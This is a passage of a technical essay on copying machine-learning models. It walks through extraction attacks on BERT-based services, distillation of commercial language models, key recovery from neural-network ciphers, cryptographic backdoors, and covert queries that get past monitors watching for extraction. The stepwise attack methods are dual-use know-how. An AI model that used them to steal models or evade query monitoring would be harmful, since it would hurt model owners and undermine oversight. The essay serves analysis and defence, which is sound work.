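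A copy stuck at 93% agreement has not learned its target by Valiant's standard, but it may be just as accurate as the target. Premise 3 is therefore false for an attacker who wants a model that does the task. It is closer to true for an attacker who needs to reproduce the target's mistakes, for example to prepare a further attack. Even then, the disagreement in these experiments comes from the limits of ordinary training and doesn't show that every efficient algorithm would fail.

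## Pretrained relatives and visible reasoning

Premise 4, that the attacker has nothing the theorem's learner lacks, fails in two common situations. The learner in a hardness theorem knows a class of functions and sees inputs with their final outputs. Someone copying a commercial model may also have the public model the owner started from, or another model trained on similar data. And if the target writes out its reasoning, the attacker sees intermediate steps as well as answers.

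A public model helps an attacker when the target's weights depend on it. It contains no information about an independently drawn random key, so a pseudorandom network built from such a key stays just as hard to learn. But suppose the owner trained public weights θ₀ a little further, to θ₀ + Δ. The attacker then only has to find Δ, and the target is one of the functions that this further training could produce. A theorem about all networks of that size leaves open whether this much smaller class is hard to learn. A small class can still be hard, for example when its functions differ only in a 128-bit key, but in the simplest case finding Δ takes only linear algebra.

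### A secret last layer

*Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks on text classifiers built on BERT, a public language model. BERT is the encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. The classifier's owner adds one private linear layer that turns the embedding into a score for each class. In the easiest case the encoder is frozen, meaning the owner trains only the private layer.

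Take a classifier that labels sentences as negative or positive and returns both probabilities, p₁ and p₂. If y is the embedding, then

ln(p₂/p₁) = w·y + β,

where w is the difference between the two classes' weights and β the difference between their constants. This is the equation for logistic regression, with embeddings in place of raw features. The attacker computes y by running the public encoder at home, so only w and β are unknown. BERT-base has an embedding width of 768, which makes 769 unknowns, and 769 sentences with independent embeddings determine them all. The model's other parameters, about 110 million, are public.

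With a width of 2, three sentences are enough. Suppose their embeddings are (1, 3), (2, 1) and (0, 2), and the service's answers give log-ratios of −0.5, 3.5 and −1.5. The equations are

w₁ + 3w₂ + β = −0.5
2w₁ + w₂ + β = 3.5
2w₂ + β = −1.5.

Subtracting the third from the other two leaves w₁ + w₂ = 1 and 2w₁ − w₂ = 5, so w = (2, −1) and β = 0.5.

The attacker needs to know the embeddings but not choose them, so ordinary sentences work as queries. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues copied a BERT-base sentiment classifier with exactly 769 queries, and the copy agreed with the target on every test sentence. For a task with three classes, they used twice as many queries as the embedding width, because rounding can make a system with the minimum number of equations unstable. They again reached 100% agreement. If a service returns only labels, each answer gives an inequality instead of an equation.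 Linear programming can then find a close approximation, but this takes more queries.

### When the encoder is different

The equations assume that the attacker's embeddings match the target's. If the owner has trained the encoder along with the last layer, the public encoder gives only approximate embeddings, and the equations have no exact solution. Agreement fell as Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues increased the encoder's learning rate. At the highest rate, solving the equations gave 83% agreement on sentiment with 1,821 queries. On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, agreement was only 44% with 3,456 queries, while guessing among the three classes would give about 33%.

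Owners have a good reason to train the encoder, since doing so in these experiments raised the target's accuracy from 75% to 91% on sentiment and from 43% to 83% on MNLI. The targets that were copied perfectly had untrained encoders and were therefore rather poor classifiers.

The attacker can adapt by first training the public encoder on the target's answers and then solving for the last layer. With 39,270 queries, a tenth the size of the MNLI training set, training alone brought agreement with a BERT-base target to 75%. Solving for the last layer afterward didn't help with this target, but it usually improved the copies a little, by at most about four percentage points.

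An unknown encoder is a smaller obstacle if it is frozen and public. The attacker can collect, say, 800 answers and test each candidate encoder against them. With any candidate, the attacker can fit 769 of the answers if their equations are independent, but only the right encoder is likely to give a solution that also predicts the remaining 31. *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (2024) treats finding the public encoder behind a service as a separate attack. If the encoder has changed, no candidate will fit exactly.

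Keeping a known part of the target fixed can even be less useful to an attacker than retraining from a good starting point. *Gecko* (2026) describes image classifiers with a public encoder and tests how attackers can use it against a target with 95.5% accuracy. After 6,400 queries, an attacker who started from the public backbone and retrained the whole copy reached 85.7% accuracy. Keeping the backbone fixed gave 83.4%, and keeping the complete public encoder fixed gave 55.8%.

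### Copies of BERT services

Attackers who only want a model that does the task don't need to solve the equations. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar et al., 2019) assumes that both owner and attacker start from BERT-large and that the attacker has none of the owner's training data. The attacker sends sentences and paragraphs from Wikipedia or random strings of words, adapted slightly to the task, and trains BERT on the answers.

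| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Target | Copy from Wikipedia text | Copy from random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 91.4% | 90.1% |
| MNLI | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 77.8% | 76.3% |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 86.1 | 79.1 |
| Yes/no questions about a passage | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | 72.7% | Not reported |

The scores for finding answers are F1 scores, which measure word overlap between the given answer and the correct one. Returning only labels, without probabilities, lowered accuracy by less than one point on the three classification tasks.

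Random words can train a good copy because BERT already represents much of what matters about language. To measure this, Krishna and colleagues trained a small network with no language pretraining beyond public word vectors. It scored 79.5 on finding answers when trained on real questions with the target's answers, so it was large enough to learn the task fairly well. It scored only 58.9 when trained on questions made from Wikipedia text, while the copy that started from BERT scored 86.1. A pretrained model can partly replace the realistic inputs that other attackers need.

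An attacker can start from a different public model than the owner did. When the target was built on BERT-base, a copy built on the larger BERT-large scored 76.3% on MNLI, slightly better than the 75.7% scored by a copy built on BERT-base. Krishna and colleagues conclude that a stronger starting model matters more than a matching one. Keeping the starting model secret therefore offers little protection against this kind of copying.

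These copies are far from functionally equivalent to their targets. On new questions made from Wikipedia text in the same way as its training questions, the answer-finding copy had an F1 agreement of only 59.2 with the target. This is partly because the task doesn't determine the answer to a nonsensical question. Five models that Krishna and colleagues trained on the same real data, with different random choices, had an average agreement of 90.4 on real test questions but only 53.0 on the nonsensical ones.

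### Small differences between related models

A student that shares the teacher's starting weights can also learn information that the answers don't appear to contain. Suppose that, in a tiny model, the student has the public weights and the teacher's weights differ from them by Δ = (3, 1). If the effect of this difference is small enough, the two models' outputs on an input x differ by about g·Δ, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Each query then gives approximately one linear equation in Δ, as in the frozen encoder example.

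If the teacher's and student's weights differ by Δ = (3, 1), their outputs on an input with gradient g = (1, −1) differ by g·Δ = 2. Training the student on the teacher's output therefore moves its weights in the direction 2 · (1, −1) = (2, −2). A step of (0.2, −0.2) leaves a difference of (2.8, 1.2), which reduces the squared length from 10 to 9.28. The second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the student as a whole moves closer. In general, the step's component along Δ is proportional to (g·Δ)², so it is never negative, whatever the input is about. This argument fails if the models start from unrelated weights, because the same weight may have a different function in each model.

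Cloud and colleagues reported an effect of this kind in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The teacher, a language model, is instructed to love cats and then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any output containing anything but numbers and separators, and train a student on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before this training, although the filtered data contains no mention of cats.

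Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B, and found the effect to be fragile. They used LoRA, a common method that leaves a public weight matrix W₀ unchanged and learns only an addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA.

Here B is a matrix with r columns, A is one with r rows, and α sets the size of the addition. The number r is called the rank. When they tried to transmit a preference for wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, this share was 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. At rank 32, it fell to about 13% when they removed the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) used in training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and they didn't find it in Llama 3.1.

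The calculation above doesn't predict these results in detail, partly because the teacher differs from the student in an instruction rather than in its weights. The experiments show that a related model can learn more from a target's answers than a reader would notice in them. They don't show that an attacker can reliably copy a whole model this way.

LoRA also shows how little an owner may be keeping secret. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and rank 8, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. If the base model is public, the attacker lacks only those 65,536 numbers for that matrix. They may still be hard to find, just as a short cryptographic key can be.

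### Distillation of commercial language models

Companies report that competitors already train on their models' answers at large scale. Asokan's *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses* lists examples of extraction from large language models, including OpenAI's January 2025 complaint that the Chinese company DeepSeek had copied ChatGPT. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' outputs.

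That month Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, through about 24,000 accounts, to three Chinese laboratories. Anthropic counted over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 150,000 by DeepSeek, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* (2026). The three companies had not commented publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

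Later reports describe much larger campaigns. According to a summary in ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic named seven laboratories in September 2026 and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single campaign by Alibaba, aimed at Claude's reasoning. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a US government advisory issued the same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies state that this significantly shortened the companies' development times and reduced their costs.

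Even these numbers are small compared with the data used to pretrain a language model. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges come to 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the roughly 15 trillion Meta used to train Llama 3. A company that distills a competitor's model this way gets most of its own model's knowledge from pretraining and uses the competitor's answers to change how its model applies that knowledge.

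How much the answers contribute is harder to establish. The accusers are competitors and a government that regards the accused companies as a threat. They count exchanges but don't compare a model trained on the answers with one trained without them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify the role of distillation in China's AI sector.

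Another, older reason for doubt comes from *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), in which Gudibande and colleagues argued that imitation mostly transfers style. They trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, and human raters judged these models competitive with ChatGPT. But more targeted tests showed little or no improvement on tasks that the collected answers didn't cover well. They recommended building better base models instead.

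That finding concerns weak base models and answers with little visible reasoning, so results could still be better with stronger models or more visible reasoning. Today's distillers start from much stronger models and collect worked solutions, which show how to reach an answer. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Magen, Joshi and Vardi, 2026) cites DeepSeek's 2025 work on its R1 model as an example of successful reasoning distillation, in which fairly simple students acquire reasoning abilities from more complex teachers. Learning theory offers an explanation for why the intermediate steps help so much.

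### Learning from steps and from final answers

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies a very simple relative of a language model. The model computes a weighted sum of the last d bits of a string, plus a constant, and appends a 1 to the string if the result is at least zero and a 0 otherwise. It then applies the same rule to the longer string. After T steps, the last bit is the answer and the other appended bits are the reasoning.

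For example, let d = 3, with weights (1, −2, 1) and constant 0. From the input 101 the first sum is 1 + 1 = 2, so the model writes 1. The last three bits are now 011, which give −2 + 1 = −1, so it writes 0. The next two bits are 0 and 1. An attacker who sees all four bits learns four facts about the unknown weights and constant b:

w₁ + w₃ + b ≥ 0
w₂ + w₃ + b < 0
w₁ + w₂ + b < 0
w₁ + b ≥ 0.

Each further example adds four more inequalities, and linear programming quickly finds weights that satisfy them all. An attacker who sees only the final 1 doesn't know which of eight combinations the three hidden bits took, and each combination would imply different inequalities. With 100 steps there are 2⁹⁹ combinations.

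Joshi and colleagues prove that the difference can determine whether learning is feasible. An algorithm can learn every such model from complete sequences of steps on random inputs, in time polynomial in d, T, the input length, 1/ε and log(1/δ). But if threshold circuits of some constant depth are hard to learn, no polynomial-time algorithm can do even slightly better than guessing on all of these models from final answers alone. That hardness assumption follows from DDH, among other assumptions. A number of examples proportional to d²/ε would contain enough information, so the obstacle is again computing time.

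The proof runs a circuit of threshold gates inside the simple model, one gate after another. In the 2025 construction, the number of steps grows roughly as the circuit's size raised to the power of its depth, so it works only for shallow circuits. In October 2026, Magen and colleagues reduced the number of steps to about the square of the circuit's size, whatever its depth. The timing of the gates matters because they all share one list of weights. If gate i writes its output at step tᵢ and gate j uses it at step tⱼ, the weight for that connection must be at position tⱼ − tᵢ in the list. With gates at steps 1, 2 and 3, the connections from first to second and from second to third would need the same position. Steps 1, 2, 5 and 7 avoid this because all six gaps between them are different.

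With this construction, learning from final answers is hard as long as one-way functions exist, which is about the weakest assumption in cryptography. The construction also covers pseudorandom functions, which no efficient attacker can learn from final answers. But if the simple model writes out the value of every gate, an attacker can learn such a function efficiently from random examples. This is consistent with the function's security, which concerns only its outputs.

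Magen and colleagues tested the idea on a trained image classifier with four hidden layers and 72.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They recorded the values of all its units on 4,000 images and trained a single repeated ReLU unit on these records. After about five minutes on one graphics processor, the copy agreed with the classifier on 99.5% of test images. Copies trained only on labels rarely reach that level. But a customer could not carry out this attack, because no ordinary interface returns the value of every unit.

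The written reasoning of a language model falls between these cases. It splits a long computation into tokens, but the text doesn't show how a large transformer computes each one. The positive theorem reduces learning the whole computation to learning a single step. A single step is easy to learn for weighted sums, but no theorem guarantees this for transformers. In practice, an attacker who starts from a strong public model can already predict most tokens of an ordinary argument, so the public model and the visible steps each make the other more useful to the attacker.

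### Steps from several sources

The benefit of visible steps can vanish if they come from more than one source. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) considers sources that always give the same correct answer but reach it by different steps. It proves that two such sources are enough to make learning cryptographically hard again, even if every example is labeled with its source and learning from either source alone would be easy.

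For example, suppose the task is to say whether a number from 0 to 9 lies in one of two secret ranges, 2–4 or 7–8. The first source checks whether the number is outside 0–1, outside 5–6, and not 9, and answers yes if all three hold. The second checks whether it is inside 2–4 or inside 7–8, and answers yes if either holds. For the number 5, the first source's steps are yes, no, yes, which reveals something about the ranges. The second source's steps are no, no.

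Now suppose the first source supplies the steps whenever the answer is yes, and the second whenever it is no. The steps are always "yes, yes, yes" or "no, no". Anyone who knows the answer could have written them, so they add no information. In the proof, a secret decryption key determines the ranges, and learning those ranges from random examples would break the cipher. The proof assumes either that certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers or that local pseudorandom generators exist.

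The 2026 paper also shows that learning can be hard when each example comes from a random, unlabeled source, if the number of sources can grow slowly with problem size. A modest set of examples from any one source would be enough to learn from, but no efficient algorithm can pick out such a set in every case. Joshi and colleagues conjecture that two sources are enough to make learning hard here too.

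Like the other hardness theorems, these are worst-case results, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge the common criticism that such results don't reflect how hard learning is in practice. The results also assume that the learner receives steps passively. If the learner can choose which examples to have explained, and each batch of explanations comes from one source, an efficient algorithm exists even when the source changes from batch to batch. The number of batches it needs grows only logarithmically with 1/ε, and the batch size doesn't depend on ε. An attacker who queries a single model that shows its reasoning is usually in an even better position, because all the steps come from the same source.

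## Building a hard-to-learn function into a network on purpose

Even if training doesn't make premise 2 true, an owner could try to make it true by writing a cipher's secret key into some of the model's weights. *Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2026) shows that the obvious way to do this is insecure and gives another that is provably secure. The owner has to set these weights by hand. Adi Shamir, who broke the knapsack cipher and co-wrote the paper, notes in slides of the same title that attempts to train a network to imitate the cipher AES have always failed, because the network memorizes its examples but can't predict new ones.

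### Ciphers written as ReLU networks

AES-128 turns a block of 128 bits into another block of 128 bits, using a 128-bit key. It consists of many small operations on bits, and a ReLU network can compute each of them by adding up units that recognize one bit pattern each. For example,

max(0, x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1)

is 1 on the input 101 and zero on the other seven three-bit inputs. A network built this way encrypts every bit string correctly, but an attacker can also send other numbers.

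If a single unit recognizes a secret 128-bit pattern, an attacker limited to bit strings may need about 2¹²⁸ queries to find it, since every wrong guess returns zero. An attacker who can submit real numbers can find it with 128. In the three-bit example, the attacker starts from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and adds 3 to one coordinate at a time. The outputs are 2.5, 0 and 2.5, and the positive outputs mark the 1s in the pattern 101.

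AES begins by combining each input bit x with a key bit k by XOR, which gives 1 if the two bits differ. The natural ReLU version is

max(0, x − k) + max(0, k − x),

which is the distance between x and k. The attacker sends x = 0.01 and then x = −0.01. If k = 0, the distance is 0.01 both times, so every later layer receives the same numbers and the two outputs are identical. If k = 1, the distances are 0.99 and 1.01, and the outputs will usually differ. Repeating the test for each bit reveals the whole key, in time proportional to its length. Gerault and colleagues tested their attack on full AES-128 and recovered the key every time.

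*Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations* (Kim, 2026) finds that longer keys and more encryption rounds don't remove the weakness, because it comes from the XOR with the key. The first round of AES-256 uses only half of the key, but *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography* (Kim and Lee, 2026) recovers the other half with about 2³⁹ queries.

An owner could block this comparison by first forcing every input into the range from 0 to 1, which turns −0.01 into 0. But AES next passes each group of eight bits through a public table called the S-box, which replaces them with eight other bits. The attacker can then move all eight input bits from 0 to 0.01 or from 1 to 0.99. If an output bit of the S-box is 1, the unit that recognized the input pattern drops from 1 to 0.92. If the output bit is 0, all its units stay at 0.

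Only the pattern 01010010 makes the S-box output eight zeros, so only that pattern keeps the final output unchanged. The attacker tries all 256 values of an input byte to find the one that produces this pattern. If that value is 11001100, the key byte is 10011110, which has a 1 wherever the two patterns differ. Recovering 16 key bytes takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 pairs of queries, the same number as in a sample run of the code for *Deep Neural Cryptography* (2026).

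### Protection against real-valued inputs

The protected version uses nearly the same formula as the lift that Chen and colleagues adapted from Daniely and Vardi. It rounds each input with the ramp

r(x) = 3 · [max(0, x − ⅓) − max(0, x − ⅔)].

This is 0 up to ⅓ and 1 from ⅔ on. Each input also feeds an alarm,

m(x) = 3 · [max(0, x) − max(0, x − ⅓) − max(0, x − ⅔) + max(0, x − 1)].

The alarm is 1 between ⅓ and ⅔, falls linearly to zero at 0 and 1, and stays zero outside that range. (Shamir's slides omit the factor 3, without which the alarm would reach only ⅓.) The network clips each output bit of the cipher to the range from 0 to 1, subtracts the sum of all the alarms, and replaces any negative result with zero.

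As in the lift, every output is zero if any input is on the ramp. In every other case, anyone who can get bit strings encrypted can calculate the output. Real-valued queries therefore reveal no more about the key than those encryptions do, and the network is as secure as AES.

The two constructions differ in how steep the ramp is. The lift has to make a function hard to learn on Gaussian inputs, which can fall anywhere, so its ramp must be narrow enough that inputs rarely land on it. With δ = 0.0001, the ramp has a slope of 5,000. Legitimate inputs to a cipher are exactly 0 or 1, so the cipher construction's ramp can fill the middle third of the interval between them with a slope of 3, and the alarm is zero on every legitimate input. Because the outputs are clipped, the construction works for any network that is correct on bits, whatever it does on other inputs.

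The protection adds a fixed number of layers, plus units in proportion to the number of inputs and outputs. In the published benchmark, it slowed encryption by 2.8% for a single block and 0.3% for 10,000 blocks. Decrypting 10,000 blocks took about 2% of the combined time for decryption and a run of GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter language model.

However, the proof assumes exact real numbers, and computers round. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and an attacker sends x = 200. The machine rounds x − ⅓ to 200 and x − ⅔ to 199, so r(x) is 3 instead of 1. The alarm is 3 · (200 − 200 − 199 + 199) = 0, so the cipher receives a 3 without any warning. For each of four standard number formats, Kim and Lee found an input value that the protection fails to turn into a bit, and used it to recover the key of the protected AES-128 with 128 queries. Forcing inputs into the range from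 0 to 1 before the rounding step blocks their attack. It is still unknown whether the whole construction can be proved secure on a machine with finite precision.

Shamir suggests that the method would also protect all the other weights in a network, because an attacker extracting weights can't tell key weights from the rest. It would stop attacks that measure slopes, at least for a network whose inputs and outputs are bits. But the proof only guarantees that unusual inputs reveal no more than ordinary ones, and ordinary ones may reveal everything. Suppose a protected network outputs 1 exactly when its first and third input bits are both 1. An attacker can send all 1s, then try inputs with a single 0, placing it in each position in turn. The output changes only when the 0 is in the first or third position, so the attacker learns the rule.

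### What a keyed component protects

Suppose a model g answers yes/no questions, and its owner adds a pseudorandom function f_s with secret key s:

F(x) = f_s(x) if x begins with twenty zeros, and F(x) = g(x) otherwise.

About one random input in a million begins with twenty zeros. No efficient attacker can predict F on new inputs of that kind better than by tossing a coin, so functionally equivalent extraction is infeasible. But a copy of g disagrees with F on only about one random input in two million, and it gives the same answer as F to every question a customer would pay for.

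The owner could use the key on more inputs, say 20% of customers' questions. A copy that guesses on those questions has at most 90% fidelity, but honest customers also receive the meaningless answers. An attacker who learns the task gets a copy more accurate than the original, as with the model that a pseudorandom function makes wrong on 5% of inputs.

Small keyed changes to every answer involve the same trade-off. If the owner shifts each score by an unpredictable amount of up to 0.01, a copy may be off by that much, but so are the answers customers receive. The shifts could disrupt an attack that measures tiny differences between scores, but they would hardly affect someone training a new model on the answers.

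A cryptographic backdoor is an extreme example of a keyed component. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) describes a construction by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir that uses digital signatures to hide a backdoor in a model. Someone with the secret key can trigger the backdoor by slightly changing any input. With query access alone, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. An attacker who copies the backdoored model therefore probably gets a copy without the backdoor, but loses nothing that any test could detect.

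Christiano and colleagues also prove that if a class of functions is efficiently learnable from random examples, a defender can efficiently detect when an input triggers a backdoor. The defender learns the function from ordinary examples, which almost never contain the trigger, and compares the learned function's prediction with the model's answer. An attacker who learns from ordinary examples likewise obtains the function without the backdoor.

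Keyed components can also be used to watermark a model, authenticate its users and trace unauthorized sharing (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025, *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*). Such a watermark could identify leaked weights, but probably not a model trained on the target's ordinary answers, because that model would have no way to learn the keyed responses.

Cryptographic hardness can also occur in a network without any cipher. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes it in random linear layers. Some pairs of different inputs give nearly the same output, but no efficient algorithm can find such a pair unless someone planted it when building the layer. Although these pairs are hard to find, the layer itself is easy to copy. If it has 1,000 input coordinates, an attacker who can query it directly learns all its weights from 1,000 queries,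 each with one coordinate set to 1 and the rest to 0.

An owner could go further and encrypt every answer, but customers would need the key to use the model. Any customer with the key can decrypt the answers and collect question-answer pairs, and an attacker can become a customer. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported used thousands of accounts. Encryption keeps out eavesdroppers, but any further protection would have to come from controlling who can ask questions and how many they can ask.

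A keyed function protects a service when customers want its unpredictable outputs. For example, a company might stamp each document with a code computed from the document and a secret key. Even after seeing a million stamped documents, an attacker can't produce the stamp for a new one. But customers of a predictive model pay for answers that follow from regularities in the world, and an attacker can learn those regularities too.

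### Hiding the code of a learnable function

Cryptographers have studied a more general version of this problem, in which the attacker has the program itself. An obfuscator rewrites a program to make it unintelligible. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, require three things of an obfuscator O for a class of programs:

1. O(P) computes the same function as P.
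2. O(P) is at most polynomially larger and slower than P.
3. For every efficient adversary A that receives O(P) and outputs one bit, there is an efficient simulator S that can only query P and outputs 1 with almost the same probability.

The third condition makes the program a "virtual black box", meaning that someone with the code can work out only those yes/no facts they could also have worked out from queries. A model that customers run on their own computers would therefore be no better protected than one behind an interface.

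A function cannot be protected against copying if an efficient algorithm can learn it from queries. Someone who has the program can run the learning algorithm, answer each of its queries by running the program, and get a new program for the same function, all without looking at the original code. They can then copy the new program as often as they like. If the learner is only accurate to within ε on the inputs that customers send, the new program has the same accuracy.

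Barak and colleagues point out that a function is trivial to obfuscate if it can be learned exactly from queries. The obfuscator runs the learner on the original program and releases the result. Anyone with query access could have produced the same code, so it reveals nothing more than queries would. For the rule about the first and third bits, the obfuscated program could contain the rule in plain words and still satisfy the definition.

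Wee (2005), in *On Obfuscating Point Functions*, proves that under a stronger definition, only these functions have obfuscators. Here the simulator must use queries to produce a whole program that no efficient test can tell from O(P). Wee shows that this is possible for a class of functions exactly when an efficient algorithm can learn the class exactly from queries. (Both the simulator and the learner may use some fixed extra information for each input length.)

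For the other direction, fix any input y and consider the test that runs a program on y and checks whether the output is P(y). O(P) passes this test. If no test can distinguish the simulator's programs from O(P) with an advantage of more than ¼, each simulated program must be right on y with probability of about ¾. We can therefore turn the simulator into a learner by generating n² independent programs, where n is the number of input bits, and taking a majority vote. For n = 128, that is 16,384 programs. The probability that the majority is wrong on a given input is at most about e^(−n²/8) = e^(−2048), so the vote is almost certainly right on all 2¹²⁸ possible inputs.

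Quantum copy protection, which Scott Aaronson proposed in 2009, has the same limit. The seller delivers a program as a quantum state that the buyer can run but, because of the laws of physics, can't simply duplicate. If the function is learnable, the buyer doesn't need to duplicate the state. They can run the program on the learner's queries and use the answers to write an ordinary program that computes the same function.

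### What protecting an unlearnable function requires

Hiding a program's code can protect a function only if the function is hard to learn, and even some hard-to-learn functions can't be protected this way. Barak and colleagues prove this with a pair of programs that share two random secret strings, α and β. Program C outputs β on the input α and zeros on everything else. Program D takes another program as input and outputs 1 if that program outputs β on α, and 0 otherwise.

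An attacker who can only query the two programs will almost certainly see nothing but zeros, because there is practically no chance of guessing α. But someone who has code for both programs, however scrambled, can give the code of C to D and get a 1. If C always output zeros, D would almost certainly return 0, so the code always reveals a fact about C that queries don't. The full proof combines C and D into a single program, and the version for circuits also uses one-way functions.

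Barak and colleagues construct pseudorandom functions whose key anyone can extract from any program that computes them. Their impossibility result also holds for constant-depth threshold circuits under standard assumptions, such as the hardness of factoring. ReLU networks can reproduce these circuits layer by layer. So an owner who releases a network with a keyed component can't assume the key is safe just because the keyed function is hard to learn from queries.

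Positive results exist for particular functions, but they need strong assumptions. Wee studies point functions, which output 1 on a single secret input, like a program that checks a password. The usual approach is to store a scrambled version of the password and compare scrambled inputs with it. Wee proves that such a method satisfies a slightly weaker form of the three conditions above, assuming there is an easily computed permutation of n-bit strings that a program of size s can reverse on at most a fraction s^c/2ⁿ of inputs, for some fixed c. For s = 2³⁰, c = 2 and n = 128, that fraction is 2⁻⁶⁸. Ordinary one-way functions only require the success rate to shrink faster than 1 over any polynomial.

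A strong assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Wee shows that obfuscating point functions would be impossible if some algorithm could decide much faster than exhaustive search whether a circuit ever outputs 1. The guarantee also covers only adversaries that output a single bit. Under the stronger definition, a function can be obfuscated only if it can be efficiently and exactly learned from queries. Point functions therefore cannot be obfuscated, because no efficient algorithm can find the secret input from queries.

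Aaronson showed that every efficiently computable function that is hard to learn can be copy-protected if everyone has access to a suitable quantum oracle, a black box they can use without seeing inside. A real scheme would need an efficient replacement for the oracle.

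## Guarantees that rest on limiting or inspecting queries

An owner who can't hide a learnable function can still control how people query it. Some networks in the hardness theorems, such as the depth-3 networks built on a local generator, are hard to learn from random examples but easy to learn for an attacker who chooses the inputs. If the owner could stop the attacker from choosing them, premise 4, that the attacker has no more than the theorem's learner, would be true by design.

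Providers can't choose their customers' inputs, but they can inspect them. Researchers have proposed many monitors meant to detect from a client's queries whether the client is copying the model. In *Covert Learning* (2021), Canetti and Karchmer described the outcome as a cat-and-mouse sequence of attacks and defenses, with no rigorous guarantee for either side. In 2023, Karchmer asked whether such monitoring could ever be proved to work.

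Karchmer calls this type of monitor an observational defense. It analyzes the distribution of a client's queries to decide whether to keep serving that client. The defense is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it detects and stops clients who try to extract the model. A defense can achieve soundness alone by refusing everyone, or completeness alone by serving everyone.

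### From hard examples to a security proof

The noisy parity problem is easy for an attacker who chooses the inputs. Learning parity with noise (LPN) is the assumption that no efficient algorithm can solve it from random examples. Suppose honest customers send random 1,000-bit strings to a model, which reports whether the number of 1s at about 32 secret positions is odd and is wrong 3% of the time. To find those positions, an attacker only has to send each string that contains a single 1 a few times.

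Such queries are easy to detect, however. Two random strings of 1,000 bits differ at about 500 positions, while two of the attacker's strings differ at no more than two. A monitor could therefore reject any client who sends two strings that differ at fewer than 400 positions. An honest client who sends 10,000 queries would have less than a 1% chance of rejection, and the attacker would be rejected after the second query.

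Suppose a monitor could ensure that no client gets more from its queries than it would get from random examples. Then no efficient client could produce a good copy of a model that is hard to learn from random examples. If one did, some efficient algorithm could produce a good copy from random examples alone, which would contradict that hardness. The proof needs average-case hardness because the provider's own model has to be hard to learn.

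Restricting the attacker's access is the most direct way to get a guarantee from a hardness theorem. The provider only has to make that access match what the theorem assumes, without putting a key into the model or changing its answers. Hardness of learning from random examples is also much easier to establish than hardness of learning with queries, as the results on random and perturbed weights show.

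The monitor is the weak point because it can inspect only the queries. It can require them to look like random examples, but the client may have information about them that the monitor lacks.

### Queries that only look random

Canetti and Karchmer's paper on covert learning shows that a learner can make queries and obtain a good hypothesis while an efficient observer who sees every query and answer finds out no more than random examples would have revealed. The definition requires an efficient simulator that receives only random examples and produces a list of queries and answers that no efficient test can distinguish from the real one. The learner's only advantage over the observer is that it knows the random choices it made when preparing the queries.

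For noisy parities with a low error rate, like the one above, Canetti and Karchmer construct a covert learner under the assumption that the problem is hard to solve from random examples. A client can therefore evade a monitor for that model whether or not the assumption holds. If it holds, the client can disguise its queries, and if it doesn't, the client can learn the model from random examples alone.

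Karchmer's 2023 theorem extends the problem to a much more ordinary class of models, those that decision trees of polynomial size can compute. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, and each result determines which bit it checks next, until it reaches a label. If LPN is sub-exponentially hard, no efficient observational defense that satisfies a basic form of completeness can be sound for such a model. Sub-exponential hardness is a stronger assumption than usual because it also rules out some algorithms that are much slower than polynomial time.

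Suppose an efficient monitor accepts 99% of clients who send random inputs. If it accepted noticeably fewer covert learners, it would be an efficient test for distinguishing their queries from random ones, which the assumption rules out. So it must also accept about 99% of covert learners, who then obtain a copy of the model.

The attack doesn't depend on how the monitor works. It is also nonadaptive, so the client can prepare all its queries before seeing any answers, and the provider gains nothing by watching how the client reacts. The way the provider stores the model doesn't matter either. A neural network that computes the same function as some small tree is just as exposed as the tree.

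### Models and inputs outside the theorem

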